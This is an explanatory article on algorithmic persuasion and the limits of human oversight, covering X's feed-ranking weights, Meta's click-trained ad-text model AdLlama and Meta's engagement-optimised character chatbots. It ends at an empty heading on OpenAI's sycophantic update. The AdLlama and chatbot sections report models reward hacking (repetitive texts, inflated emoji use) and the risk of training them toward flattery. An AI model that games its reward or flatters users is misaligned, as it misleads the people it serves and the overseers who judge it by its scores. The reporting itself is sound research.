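# Scalable algorithmic persuasion: content optimised for measured behaviour and the limits of human oversight

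## What it means to optimise content for behaviour

Scalable algorithmic persuasion is the use of software to choose or write content for large numbers of people and adjust it to increase a measured behaviour, such as clicks, replies, purchases or return visits. Social media feeds, some chatbots and the tools that place online advertisements work this way. It is scalable because one system can fit a different message to each of several million people. Most of those messages go out without a human reading them first.

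Persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. The term is neutral, and applies both to a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking and to a charity that asks for money. Suppose the charity buys advertisements on a social network to raise donations. Donations are rare, often arrive late, and many come through channels where nobody can link them to an advertisement. Clicks arrive within seconds and the network counts every one, so the charity measures clicks instead.

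### The feedback loop

The charity uploads several variants of its advertisement, which differ in wording or image. The network shows one variant to a user and records whether the user clicks. It then updates its estimate of which variant draws clicks from which kind of user, and uses the new estimate to choose what to show next. Each showing of one item to one user is called an impression, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. Engagement is any recorded interaction with content, including clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and messages sent.

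Click-through rates in real campaigns are low. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, Adena and Hager (2024) studied a two-week Facebook campaign for Save the Children in Germany in November 2017. About 2.25 million impressions produced about 16,200 clicks on the video, a click-through rate of 0.7 per cent, and about 1,500 clicks on the button linking to the charity's website.

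A feed runs the same loop with posts in place of advertisements. Its software is a recommender system, which selects and orders existing content for each user. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a minimal version. A model f takes a number x between 0 and 1 that summarises a user's past clicks, and predicts whether the user will show interest in an item, ŷ = f(x). The platform shows the item and observes the result y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none. It adds the pair (x, y) to its data, retrains the model and starts again. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the system chooses among many items. It gives each item i a score R(u, i, t), its estimated relevance to user u at time t, and shows the k items with the highest scores. On a large platform, the score usually comes from a formula that combines several predicted reactions. In the paper's model,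 users also choose some items without a recommendation.

People can click only on items the system shows them, so the data in this loop record how they responded to the system's earlier choices. The people represented in the data can also change. In one simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, new users replace those who leave the platform, and an initially unbiased mix of two groups settles into a biased one.

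Users may also change. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving that user. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a recommender that maximises engagement while its recommendations move users' opinions, which then affect later recommendations. They prove that users who know about this influence can limit the shift by consuming less, and still get some value from the platform. The result comes from mathematics and numerical experiments, so it shows that such shifts can happen, but not how large they are on any real platform.

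*The Algorithmic Persuasion Framework in online communication* (Zarouali, Boerman and colleagues, 2022) defines algorithmic persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence people through online communication that algorithms mediate. Its framework has five components. For the charity, the input is data about users, the algorithm matches variants to people, and the persuasion attempt is the advertisement as a user sees it. The persuasion process is whatever makes the advertisement work, such as its relevance to the user or a note that friends have already given. The effects can be intended, such as a donation, or unintended, such as a loss of privacy, and they become new input. Zarouali and colleagues regard this circularity as the main difference from traditional persuasion, where a poster stays the same however people react to it. The framework is meant for sorting research questions and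 does not predict how strong any effect will be.

### The metric and the goal

A target metric is the measured behaviour that a system is built to increase. The charity's target metric is clicks but its goal is donations, so clicks are a proxy, a metric used in place of something harder to measure.

Adena and Hager could check how good a proxy clicks were for donations. They assigned German postal districts at random to receive the campaign or not, then counted all donations to Save the Children from each district, through any channel, until the end of the year. Within the campaign they compared a video that aimed to arouse empathy with one that stressed the charity's effectiveness. This was in essence an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares their behaviour, except that the units were districts. The empathy video got more clicks, 7,182 per million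 impressions against 6,636. Over the whole period, however, the estimated gain in donations was about €15 per million inhabitants per day for the empathy video and €21 for the effectiveness video. The difference between those gains is well within chance, so the study does not show that either video raised more money, but a manager who looked only at clicks would have chosen the empathy video.

The same experiment varied how much control Facebook's software had over where the video was shown. Half of the treated districts each had a fixed budget, and in the rest the software could allocate impressions freely. Free allocation raised clicks per impression on the video by about 17 per cent. The long-run gains in donation revenue were similar in the two groups, at roughly €19 and €17 per million inhabitants per day.

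Engagement is a proxy in feeds as well, and a better one than its critics sometimes allow. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray points out that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on what matters to them. But *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2018 admission by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the platform's rules, even among people who later say they disliked them. *Better Feeds* also distinguishes clicks, which are quick and ambiguous, from survey answers and settings that the user has deliberately changed, which take more effort and leave less doubt about what the user wanted. How well a metric stands in for a goal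 depends a good deal on which of these signals it counts.

### Choosing content and writing it

A recommender system can show only what somebody has already made. If the charity uploads six variants, a person can read all six before the campaign starts. A generative model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write a new variant for every user and a new reply at every turn of a conversation. Developers can also train the model to write text that scores well on a metric. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well a text will score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the generative model more likely to produce text with a high predicted score.

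Both kinds of system allow personalisation, which means using a profile or past behaviour to fit content to a particular user. Systems that select existing content mostly match it to users, for example by showing an animal lover an appeal about dogs. Systems that generate content can tailor it, so that two people receive different arguments for the same appeal and neither knows of the other's version.

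*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) argues that conversation adds risks. A chatbot can adjust its approach to what the user has just written, and over a long exchange it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. Humans review very few of these conversations because there are so many.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

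Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Coercion works by leaving people no acceptable alternative, as when a manager threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses to work late. The staff understand what is going on, and their judgement is intact. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish coercion from persuasion, which its target can in theory resist. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons.

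People disagree about where manipulation begins, and the law has its own definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues define it by the process of influence. They call a generated text manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the quality or independence of people's decisions. That damage is a harm even when the result is good. Honest argument can also have bad results, as when sound advice about diet leads someone into an eating disorder.

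The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their account, manipulators usually target people and exploit their weaknesses, but only the hiding is essential. Influence can count as open even if people cannot name the psychological mechanism at work on them. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet knows roughly that a health authority wants to frighten people out of smoking. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to move smokers on to drink, the influence would have been hidden, and smokers could fairly feel manipulated.

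Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, also philosophers, reject that condition because many human weaknesses still affect people who know about them, so manipulation can be quite open. Their wider subject is "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions that shape their behaviour. The term covers feeds, search results and advertising.

Suppose the charity has a film about a disease that kills children, and every statement in it is true. Anxious people click on it most, so the software soon shows it to almost nobody else. Shown to everyone, the film would be an ordinary emotional appeal, and emotion has a proper place in deciding what to do. Targeting anxious people makes its use objectionable on three accounts, even though the film is true. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation as such, since giving a person reasons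 that fit her situation is part of arguing well, but they count frightening messages aimed at highly neurotic people as manipulation. The hidden-influence account leads to a similar verdict, because the viewer doesn't know that she was shown the film because she is anxious. Benn and Lazar would also object to the concealment, since people who knew of such tailoring might well resist it.

Automation complicates this case, because nobody at the charity decided to frighten anxious people. The loop came to do so by optimising for clicks. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation requires intention, so on a strict reading this is not yet manipulation, although they could reply that a charity that discovers the pattern and leaves it running has adopted it. The definition of manipulative outputs in El-Sayed and colleagues depends on likely effects and doesn't require intention, which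 makes it easier to apply when judging an optimising system.

The accounts disagree more sharply about open pressure. Uber's app automatically queued a driver's next ride before the driver had decided whether to keep working. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that this is not clearly manipulation, because drivers can see what is happening. Anyone who thinks exploiting inertia is enough for manipulation will disagree, and El-Sayed and colleagues include default settings among the mechanisms of persuasion they examine. When a person needs a service for work and it demands consent to tracking, the case is closer to coercion, because the user lacks a reasonable alternative, even though the service hides nothing and exploits no bias.

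Benn and Lazar point out that most targeted messages have only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour, which they think makes the wrong to each person less serious. The effect across a population can still be considerable. They call this stochastic manipulation, and they worry most about the power it gives to the few who control the system. The Save the Children campaign was not obviously manipulative, but it shows how small individual effects can add up. It added about 0.2 donations per million inhabitants per day to a base of 1.8. Hardly anyone in Germany behaved differently, yet Adena and Hager estimate that the charity took in €1.45 for every euro it spent.

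### What a human can oversee

People can control such a system through individual items of content, the objective or the outcomes. In item review, a person or a program judges each item on its own. At the charity, somebody watches the film and checks that it is true and decent. The frightening film passes because the problem is who sees it, which the reviewer cannot learn from watching it.

In objective oversight, people set what the system maximises and the limits it must work within. The charity might have it maximise completed donations instead of clicks, or forbid it to use any data that could reveal a user's state of mind. This requires far fewer decisions than reading every message, but it also requires access to the system's settings, and someone must foresee which limits will matter.

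Outcome oversight looks at the system's measured effects on users. Its basic tool is the holdout, a group of users whom the platform keeps off a system or a change for a long time to compare them with everyone else. Researchers often report the difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people usually vary. If the SD of weekly time on an app is 100 minutes, a change of 10 minutes is an effect of 0.1 SD. Moehring and colleagues recommend holdouts of at least twelve months with independent audits. They also recommend publishing samples of widely seen content and disclosing ranking weights, so their proposals cover all three levels of oversight.

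Outcomes can also include effects nobody set out to measure. Adena and Hager found statistically weak evidence that similar charities lost donations in the districts where Save the Children advertised. No one could have detected that loss by watching the videos or counting clicks.

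## Finding out what a feed is ranked for

X, formerly Twitter, is the only large social network to have published code from the system that ranks its feed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Twitter first released code in March 2023. X later replaced that system and published code for the new one in January 2026, with large additions in May and August. The releases cover For You, a feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

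### How X assembles a feed

The notes to X's May release (X, 2026) describe the steps its software takes each time a user opens the feed. The software first retrieves candidates, the posts that might appear. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a machine-learning system named Phoenix finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One part of Phoenix turns the user's past likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, and another part turns every post into a list of the same length. The software retrieves the posts whose lists match the user's most closely. This method is rough, but it can cut millions of posts down to a few thousand.

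Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

Phoenix uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a number of actions on each remaining post. X's May notes list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author. Four are signs of dislike: marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model scores each post independently, so its estimates for a post don't depend on which others are in the same batch.

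The software combines the predictions into one score per post, adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. In the August code it keeps the top 50, removes any that break X's visibility rules, and sends the user 35.

### The weighted score

To combine the predictions, X uses a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user will take action i, and weightᵢ is a fixed number that sets how much the action counts. Actions the platform wants have positive weights, and actions such as blocking have negative ones.

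In this invented example, a feed predicts only likes, replies and blocks, and weights them 1, 1 and −10. Post A is a pleasant photograph and post B is a provocative opinion.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(block) | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

With the original weights, post B scores 0.04 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.07 and comes second. If somebody raises the reply weight to 5, B's replies contribute 0.40 instead of 0.08, and B ranks first by a wide margin. The order switches once the reply weight passes about 1.6. Because the same weights apply to all users, changing this one number changes what everyone sees, even though nobody has edited a post or retrained the model.

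X's real weights became public in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The negative weights are larger: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. With these weights, post A would score 0.10 and post B 0.26. B would stay ahead until the predicted chance of a block reached about 1 per cent.

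People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. The weights multiply the probability that the viewer will report the post, not the number of people who have reported it. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would have no effect. If a report were exactly a thousandth as likely as a like, the report term would on average subtract a little less than half of what the like term adds. An overseer who wants to know what a feed rewards therefore needs the typical probabilities as well as the weights.

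According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. X can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. Finally, the software that places advertisements may reorder posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

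People at X still set many rules around the model by hand, and an overseer can read those rules without knowing any machine learning. X's claim in its notes to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" may be true of how the model itself judges relevance.

### What X has published and what it has withheld

The January release described the formula but left out the weights, which X said was for "security reasons". PPC Land (2026) found that the release also lacked the trained model, the training data and any code for ranking advertisements, although Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to release the advertising code.

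In May, X added code for placing advertisements and a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. The model's documentation, *Phoenix*, describes this version as a frozen snapshot, whereas the live model is larger and trains continuously on new data. X's main notes list two layers for the small version, but the model's documentation lists four. In August, X released the weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains and runs the live model.

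| Release | Weights | Trained ranking model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published in a separate file | Withheld | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small frozen version | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Published | Small frozen version | Synthetic substitute |

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found that the August code also omits the instructions X gives a language model that looks for coordinated spam among replies. X withheld them on the grounds that publishing them would make the system easier to game. Fixed checks can overrule the model, but if they confirm its finding, the reply's ranking score drops to zero.

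The rest of that code contained two policies that X's announcement had not mentioned. The system doesn't check for this kind of spam in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it exempts accounts with a grey badge, which marks governments and multilateral organisations. An outsider would have struggled to discover either policy by watching the feed.

Published weights also go out of date. NYU CSMaP's *what can we learn from twitters open source algorithm* reports that in 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, so a reply weighed 54 times as much as a like. By August 2026 it weighed ten times as much. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick, who tracks the changes with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight for "not interested" changed four times between August and about the end of November, going from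 −43.2 to −55.72. The penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, though Mick presents the change as a stiffer penalty.

Mick also found code that would stop counting predicted replies for posts designed to attract them. The last switch needed to activate it isn't in the public code, so he can't confirm that X has turned it on, though he thinks it probably has.

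Other platforms describe their feeds in words. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists predictions, such as the likelihood that a user will skip a story, and the signals that influence each one, such as how many stories the user has seen in the past 28 days. A list like this gives the terms of the sum but not their weights, and the order of posts A and B in the earlier example depended on the weights.

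### Ranking for behaviour weeks later

X's score mostly concerns what a user does within seconds or minutes of seeing a post. Some platforms have started to rank for behaviour weeks or months later. In another invented example, an app recommends two podcasts. 40 per cent of users play the first when it is recommended, and 5 per cent of those listen once a week for the next eight weeks. Only 20 per cent play the second, but 30 per cent of those keep listening. A system that counts immediate plays scores the first podcast twice as high. Over the whole period, however, the second brings more listens per recommendation on average: 0.20 × (1 + 0.30 × 8) = 0.68, compared with 0.40 × (1 + 0.05 × 8) = 0.56 for the first.

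Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao applied this idea to podcast recommendations at Spotify in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023). They modelled the lasting listening habit that a recommendation might start, and in A/B tests their system did much better on long-term listening than systems that optimised short-term proxies. A habit takes weeks to show, so *Impatient Bandits* (2023), by Thomas McDonald and colleagues, predicts two months of listening from the first days of data and revises the prediction as more data arrive.

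Reinforcement learning suits such targets because it credits an action with rewards that come later. Qingpeng Cai and colleagues used it at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023). Their system learns to choose the weights in the ranking formula at each request so as to shorten the time before users open the app again.

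Jonathan Stray's point about people who keep coming back favours a longer horizon, though a habit they regret would produce the same figures. A longer horizon also gives the system more room to increase its reward through shifts in users' preferences. Where a learning system picks the weights, there is no fixed list to publish. An overseer can still read the reward, but has to run the system to find out which behaviour it favours in pursuing that reward.

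### Very large advertising models

In advertising, the models that make the predictions have recently grown larger. Meta's largest is GEM, described in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It learns from all of Meta's advertising platforms, whereas each place an advertisement could appear and each advertising goal used to have its own prediction system. It predicts clicks and conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. GEM is too slow and expensive to score every advertisement as users scroll, so Meta passes what it has learnt on to smaller models that can. Someone who inspected only the smaller models would miss GEM, where much of the learning happens.

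Meta's engineers credit GEM with increasing conversions by 18.9 per cent and click-through rate by 12 per cent. For targeted users, they report additional conversion gains of 5.8 per cent on Facebook, 4.1 per cent on Instagram and 1.6 per cent outside Meta's apps over the past year. These gains are relative, so a 12 per cent improvement would raise the Save the Children campaign's click-through rate from 0.7 per cent to about 0.78 per cent. Meta's apps reach 3.6 billion people a day.

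Meta has published papers on the model's architecture and on the method for passing its knowledge to smaller models, so outside engineers can test the techniques. They can't rerun the comparison behind the gains, because that would require Meta's models and user records.

The conversions a platform records may include purchases people would have made anyway. An advertiser can better estimate the sales its advertisements cause by leaving randomly chosen regions without advertisements and comparing total sales, as Adena and Hager did with donations.

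### What published code leaves out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined Twitter's 2023 code release in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that the code of an engagement-ranking system reveals little about its effects, because such systems follow a well-known template. In his view, the effects depend on how the platform configures the system, what its trained models have learnt, and how users and the system influence each other over time.

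The 2026 releases support Narayanan's point about configuration. He had noticed that Twitter's code didn't include its weights, because the company changed them often and stored them elsewhere. In January 2026 X published code without weights, and researchers could do very little with it. The weights published in August were far more useful. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find that Twitter didn't seem to predict how long users would pause over a post, since that target favours trashy material that people stare at but would never share. The August 2026 code includes this prediction, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. Ten seconds would add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. The practical effect depends on the model's actual predictions.

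Narayanan thought that Twitter couldn't release its models without violating users' privacy. X has nevertheless released a small version of its Phoenix model, with about 537,000 sports posts and a sample user who has liked three of them. Anyone can change the sample user's history and watch the ranking change. This is a good way to learn how such a model behaves, but it can't explain a real feed, because the live model is larger and has kept learning.

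Training data would help too. Narayanan expects two different algorithms trained on the same data to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that as decisions move into neural networks, even X's own engineers lose sight of how the system makes them. That is a problem for X's stated aim, quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), that people should be able to work out for themselves "why they see particular content". The published code shows which rules applied to a post, but the probabilities that decided its place in the feed come from a model that users don't have.

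The published code may also differ from the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to compare the two. A month later, Onyx Digital Intelligence judged that nobody outside X could make that comparison without the live model's parameters.

How users and the system influence each other is the hardest thing to learn from code, even when the release is complete. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people, because feedback between users and the system could have made the real gain smaller or larger. Similarly, X now multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, but only an experiment on users can measure how much this reduces the posts' reach.

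## Systems that write content with user behaviour as the reward

Meta used records of past clicks to train AdLlama, a language model that suggests wording for Facebook advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by current or former Meta employees, describes how the model was trained and what happened when thousands of advertisers were given it.

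AdLlama works inside a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser writes a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five variants of one advertisement. Facebook's delivery software then favours the variants that perform best.

Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a model that had learnt to imitate advertisements rewritten by a larger model, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". An improved version also learnt from examples written by paid contractors, but neither model learnt from clicks.

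### From clicks to a reward model

The click-through rate of an advertisement depends on its picture, audience and product as well as its wording, so Meta's engineers needed comparisons in which only the wording differed. They already had such comparisons because, before the AI tool existed, many advertisers wrote several texts for the same advertisement and let Facebook test them against each other. Jiang and colleagues took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each and formed about 7 million pairs of advertisements that were identical apart from the main text. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred.

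They then trained a reward model on these pairs. It gives a text y a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that one text will beat the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded results as well as possible. The engineers also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts.

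On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Many of the recorded winners won by luck, which makes the model look less accurate than it is. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and each gets 2,000 impressions, the worse one will come out ahead about a third of the time. The model is still a weak guide to any single text, but it is useful because training uses its scores a great many times, so a small edge can add up.

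### The training objective

AdLlama started out as the improved imitation model. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to write texts that maximise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score, a prediction of how well the text will do with clicks.

The second term penalises the model in training, π, for drifting from the original model, π_ref (the reference model). KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to each possible text, and it grows as they diverge. β sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of drift.

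The third term penalises length, counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes. The engineers added it because the model tended to write texts that were too long. In an invented example where α is 0.01, a 60-token text scoring 1.2 is left with 0.6, while a 100-token text scoring 1.4 is left with 0.4. Leaving drift aside, training would favour the shorter text.

The drift penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for texts like those it was trained on. Without that similarity, a language model can produce texts that score highly for bad reasons, which is known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this when, after a certain number of training steps, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising. To choose a version from before the decline, the team monitored training with another reward model, trained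 on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts.

The objective does not measure whether a text is true. A false claim lowers the model's score only if it makes the text resemble ones that drew fewer clicks, or makes it very unlike what the original model would have written. Anyone who can read the formula can see this gap without looking at the advertisements. In the 2024 version of the tool, advertisers had to catch false claims themselves.

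### The trial on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran an A/B test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama and the rest got the improved imitation model. Jiang and colleagues compared the two groups' click-through rates on new ads in Facebook's mobile feed, excluding ads meant only to raise brand awareness.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher, or roughly 3.3 per cent instead of 3.1 per cent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 per cent range for this gain from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total impressions, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives 3.44 per cent with AdLlama and 3.04 per cent without it, a gain of about 13 per cent.

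Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variants, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. However, some of the extra clicks may have come from Facebook's delivery software having more variants to choose from, not from better wording. The comparison group also had an AI tool, so the trial doesn't show how AdLlama compares with human copywriters.

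Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are so rare that data on them would be too noisy for training. AdLlama also had only one round of training, on old advertisements written by people. If Meta fed the results of the model's own texts back into training, the model could try new styles and pick up trends. The training did not account for whether advertisers would be willing to use a text, although in this version of the tool a generated text could run only after the advertiser selected it.

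### How many impressions it takes to see the difference

A rise from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent means two more clicks per thousand impressions. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of impressions, n, that each version needs in an A/B test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates. The figure 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.031 and p₂ = 0.033, the result is 7.84 × 0.06195 / 0.000004, or about 120,000 impressions per version. One version would then get around 3,750 clicks and the other around 4,000. The formula assumes that impressions are independent, but the same person may see an advertisement several times, so a real test needs more impressions.

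A large platform can easily supply these numbers, and so can a single campaign. At the Save the Children campaign's much lower click-through rate of 0.7 per cent, detecting the same relative gain would take about 510,000 impressions per version. That campaign had 2.25 million impressions in two weeks, enough to run the test twice.

No reader could notice such a difference. Somebody who saw each version a hundred times would click about three times on either. A reviewer comparing the two texts has no click data. Even a reward model trained on 7 million pairs picked the winner only 57 per cent of the time. A reviewer can still judge whether each text is true and decent, but can't tell which one the system will favour or how much the better one will influence a million people.

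### What is left for the advertiser

Meta planned to automate advertising completely by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. An advertiser would submit a budget and either a product image or a web address, and Meta's software would make and target the advertisements.

Meta has automated much of the advertising process. With its Advantage+ settings, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). The software decides who sees which version, where and at what price. In June 2026 Meta added a tool that identifies which advertisements are doing well, generates new ones on that basis and tests them. It uses a brand's earlier posts and advertisements as examples of its style, and was at first available only to selected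 advertisers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Hale (2026) writes in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers need only provide context and guidance. In October Meta was still testing additions, including a feature that offers insights into creative material (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

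The June tool uses the results of one batch of advertisements to shape the next, which AdLlama's single round of training did not do. This feedback loop runs within an advertiser's own campaigns, whether or not Meta also retrains the underlying model on the results.

The advertiser's approval has become less certain too. In October 2026, advertising agencies complained that Advantage+ had added links, translations and AI-generated images to advertisements without their opting in, and one company, Exverus, pulled live advertisements. Yet advertisers are solely responsible for such edits under terms that took effect on 30 October, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the same terms allow Meta to crawl advertisers' websites. If the agencies are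 right, a charity could be responsible for a picture that nobody on its staff had seen.

Meta cites an average return of $4.13 per advertising dollar as evidence that its AI improvements work. PPC Land (2026) points out that this figure covers more than a million campaigns, some of which did far better and some far worse. A single advertiser can't tell from it whether giving up control was worthwhile.

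### Meta's character chatbots

With a chatbot, developers can measure whether the user answers, how long the conversation lasts and whether the user comes back. Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create and share chatbots with their own names and personalities. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, eight of which it deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

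They measure engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test, such as days, in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average total engagement of users who engage at least once. The formulas don't specify which behaviour counts as engagement.

Suppose that in one week three people chat on seven days, three days and one day, and send 30, 10 and 2 messages. Breadth is 11 out of 21 possible days, or 52 per cent, and depth is 14 messages per person. If the person who sent 2 messages stops using the chatbot, depth rises to 20, although nobody has sent more messages than before. Breadth falls to 48 per cent, which reflects the lost user. Anyone shown a rise in depth should therefore ask for breadth as well.

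Meta tested each new version for seven days against the current one, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch increased engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent, and version 14 raised them by 8.8 and 11.2 per cent. Version 10 raised breadth by 2.1 per cent, mainly because the model began to send images unprompted when it predicted that they would enrich the conversation.

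User behaviour shapes this training less directly than it shaped AdLlama's. The main reward comes from a model trained on the judgements of paid annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up would learn to flatter. They also tended to give a thumbs-up for the final answer rather than for a useful clarifying question. The team used the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up only as extra scores when selecting replies for the model to imitate. It also measured users' behaviour in A/B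 tests to see whether a version had worked.

Even so, version 12 learnt to raise its reward-model score rather than appeal to people, and it started using far more emojis. In 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from real users, the reward model preferred its reply to the previous version's. The usual range is 50 to 65 per cent. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning. This protects the target metric, but it wouldn't catch a version that increased engagement in a way that was bad for users.

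Correcting the reward doesn't always fix the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model saw them, so that emojis could no longer raise the reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied and exaggerated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta runs automatic safety classifiers when it updates the model, when someone creates or changes a character, and while people chat. The system rejects characters that fail a required rule, passes doubtful ones to human reviewers, and blocks unsafe prompts and replies. A new model must pass automated tests and a review by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. These checks screen for forbidden content, and a seven-day engagement test can't show whether people grow lonelier or more dependent over several months, so neither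 would reveal slow harm from replies that are each acceptable on their own.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

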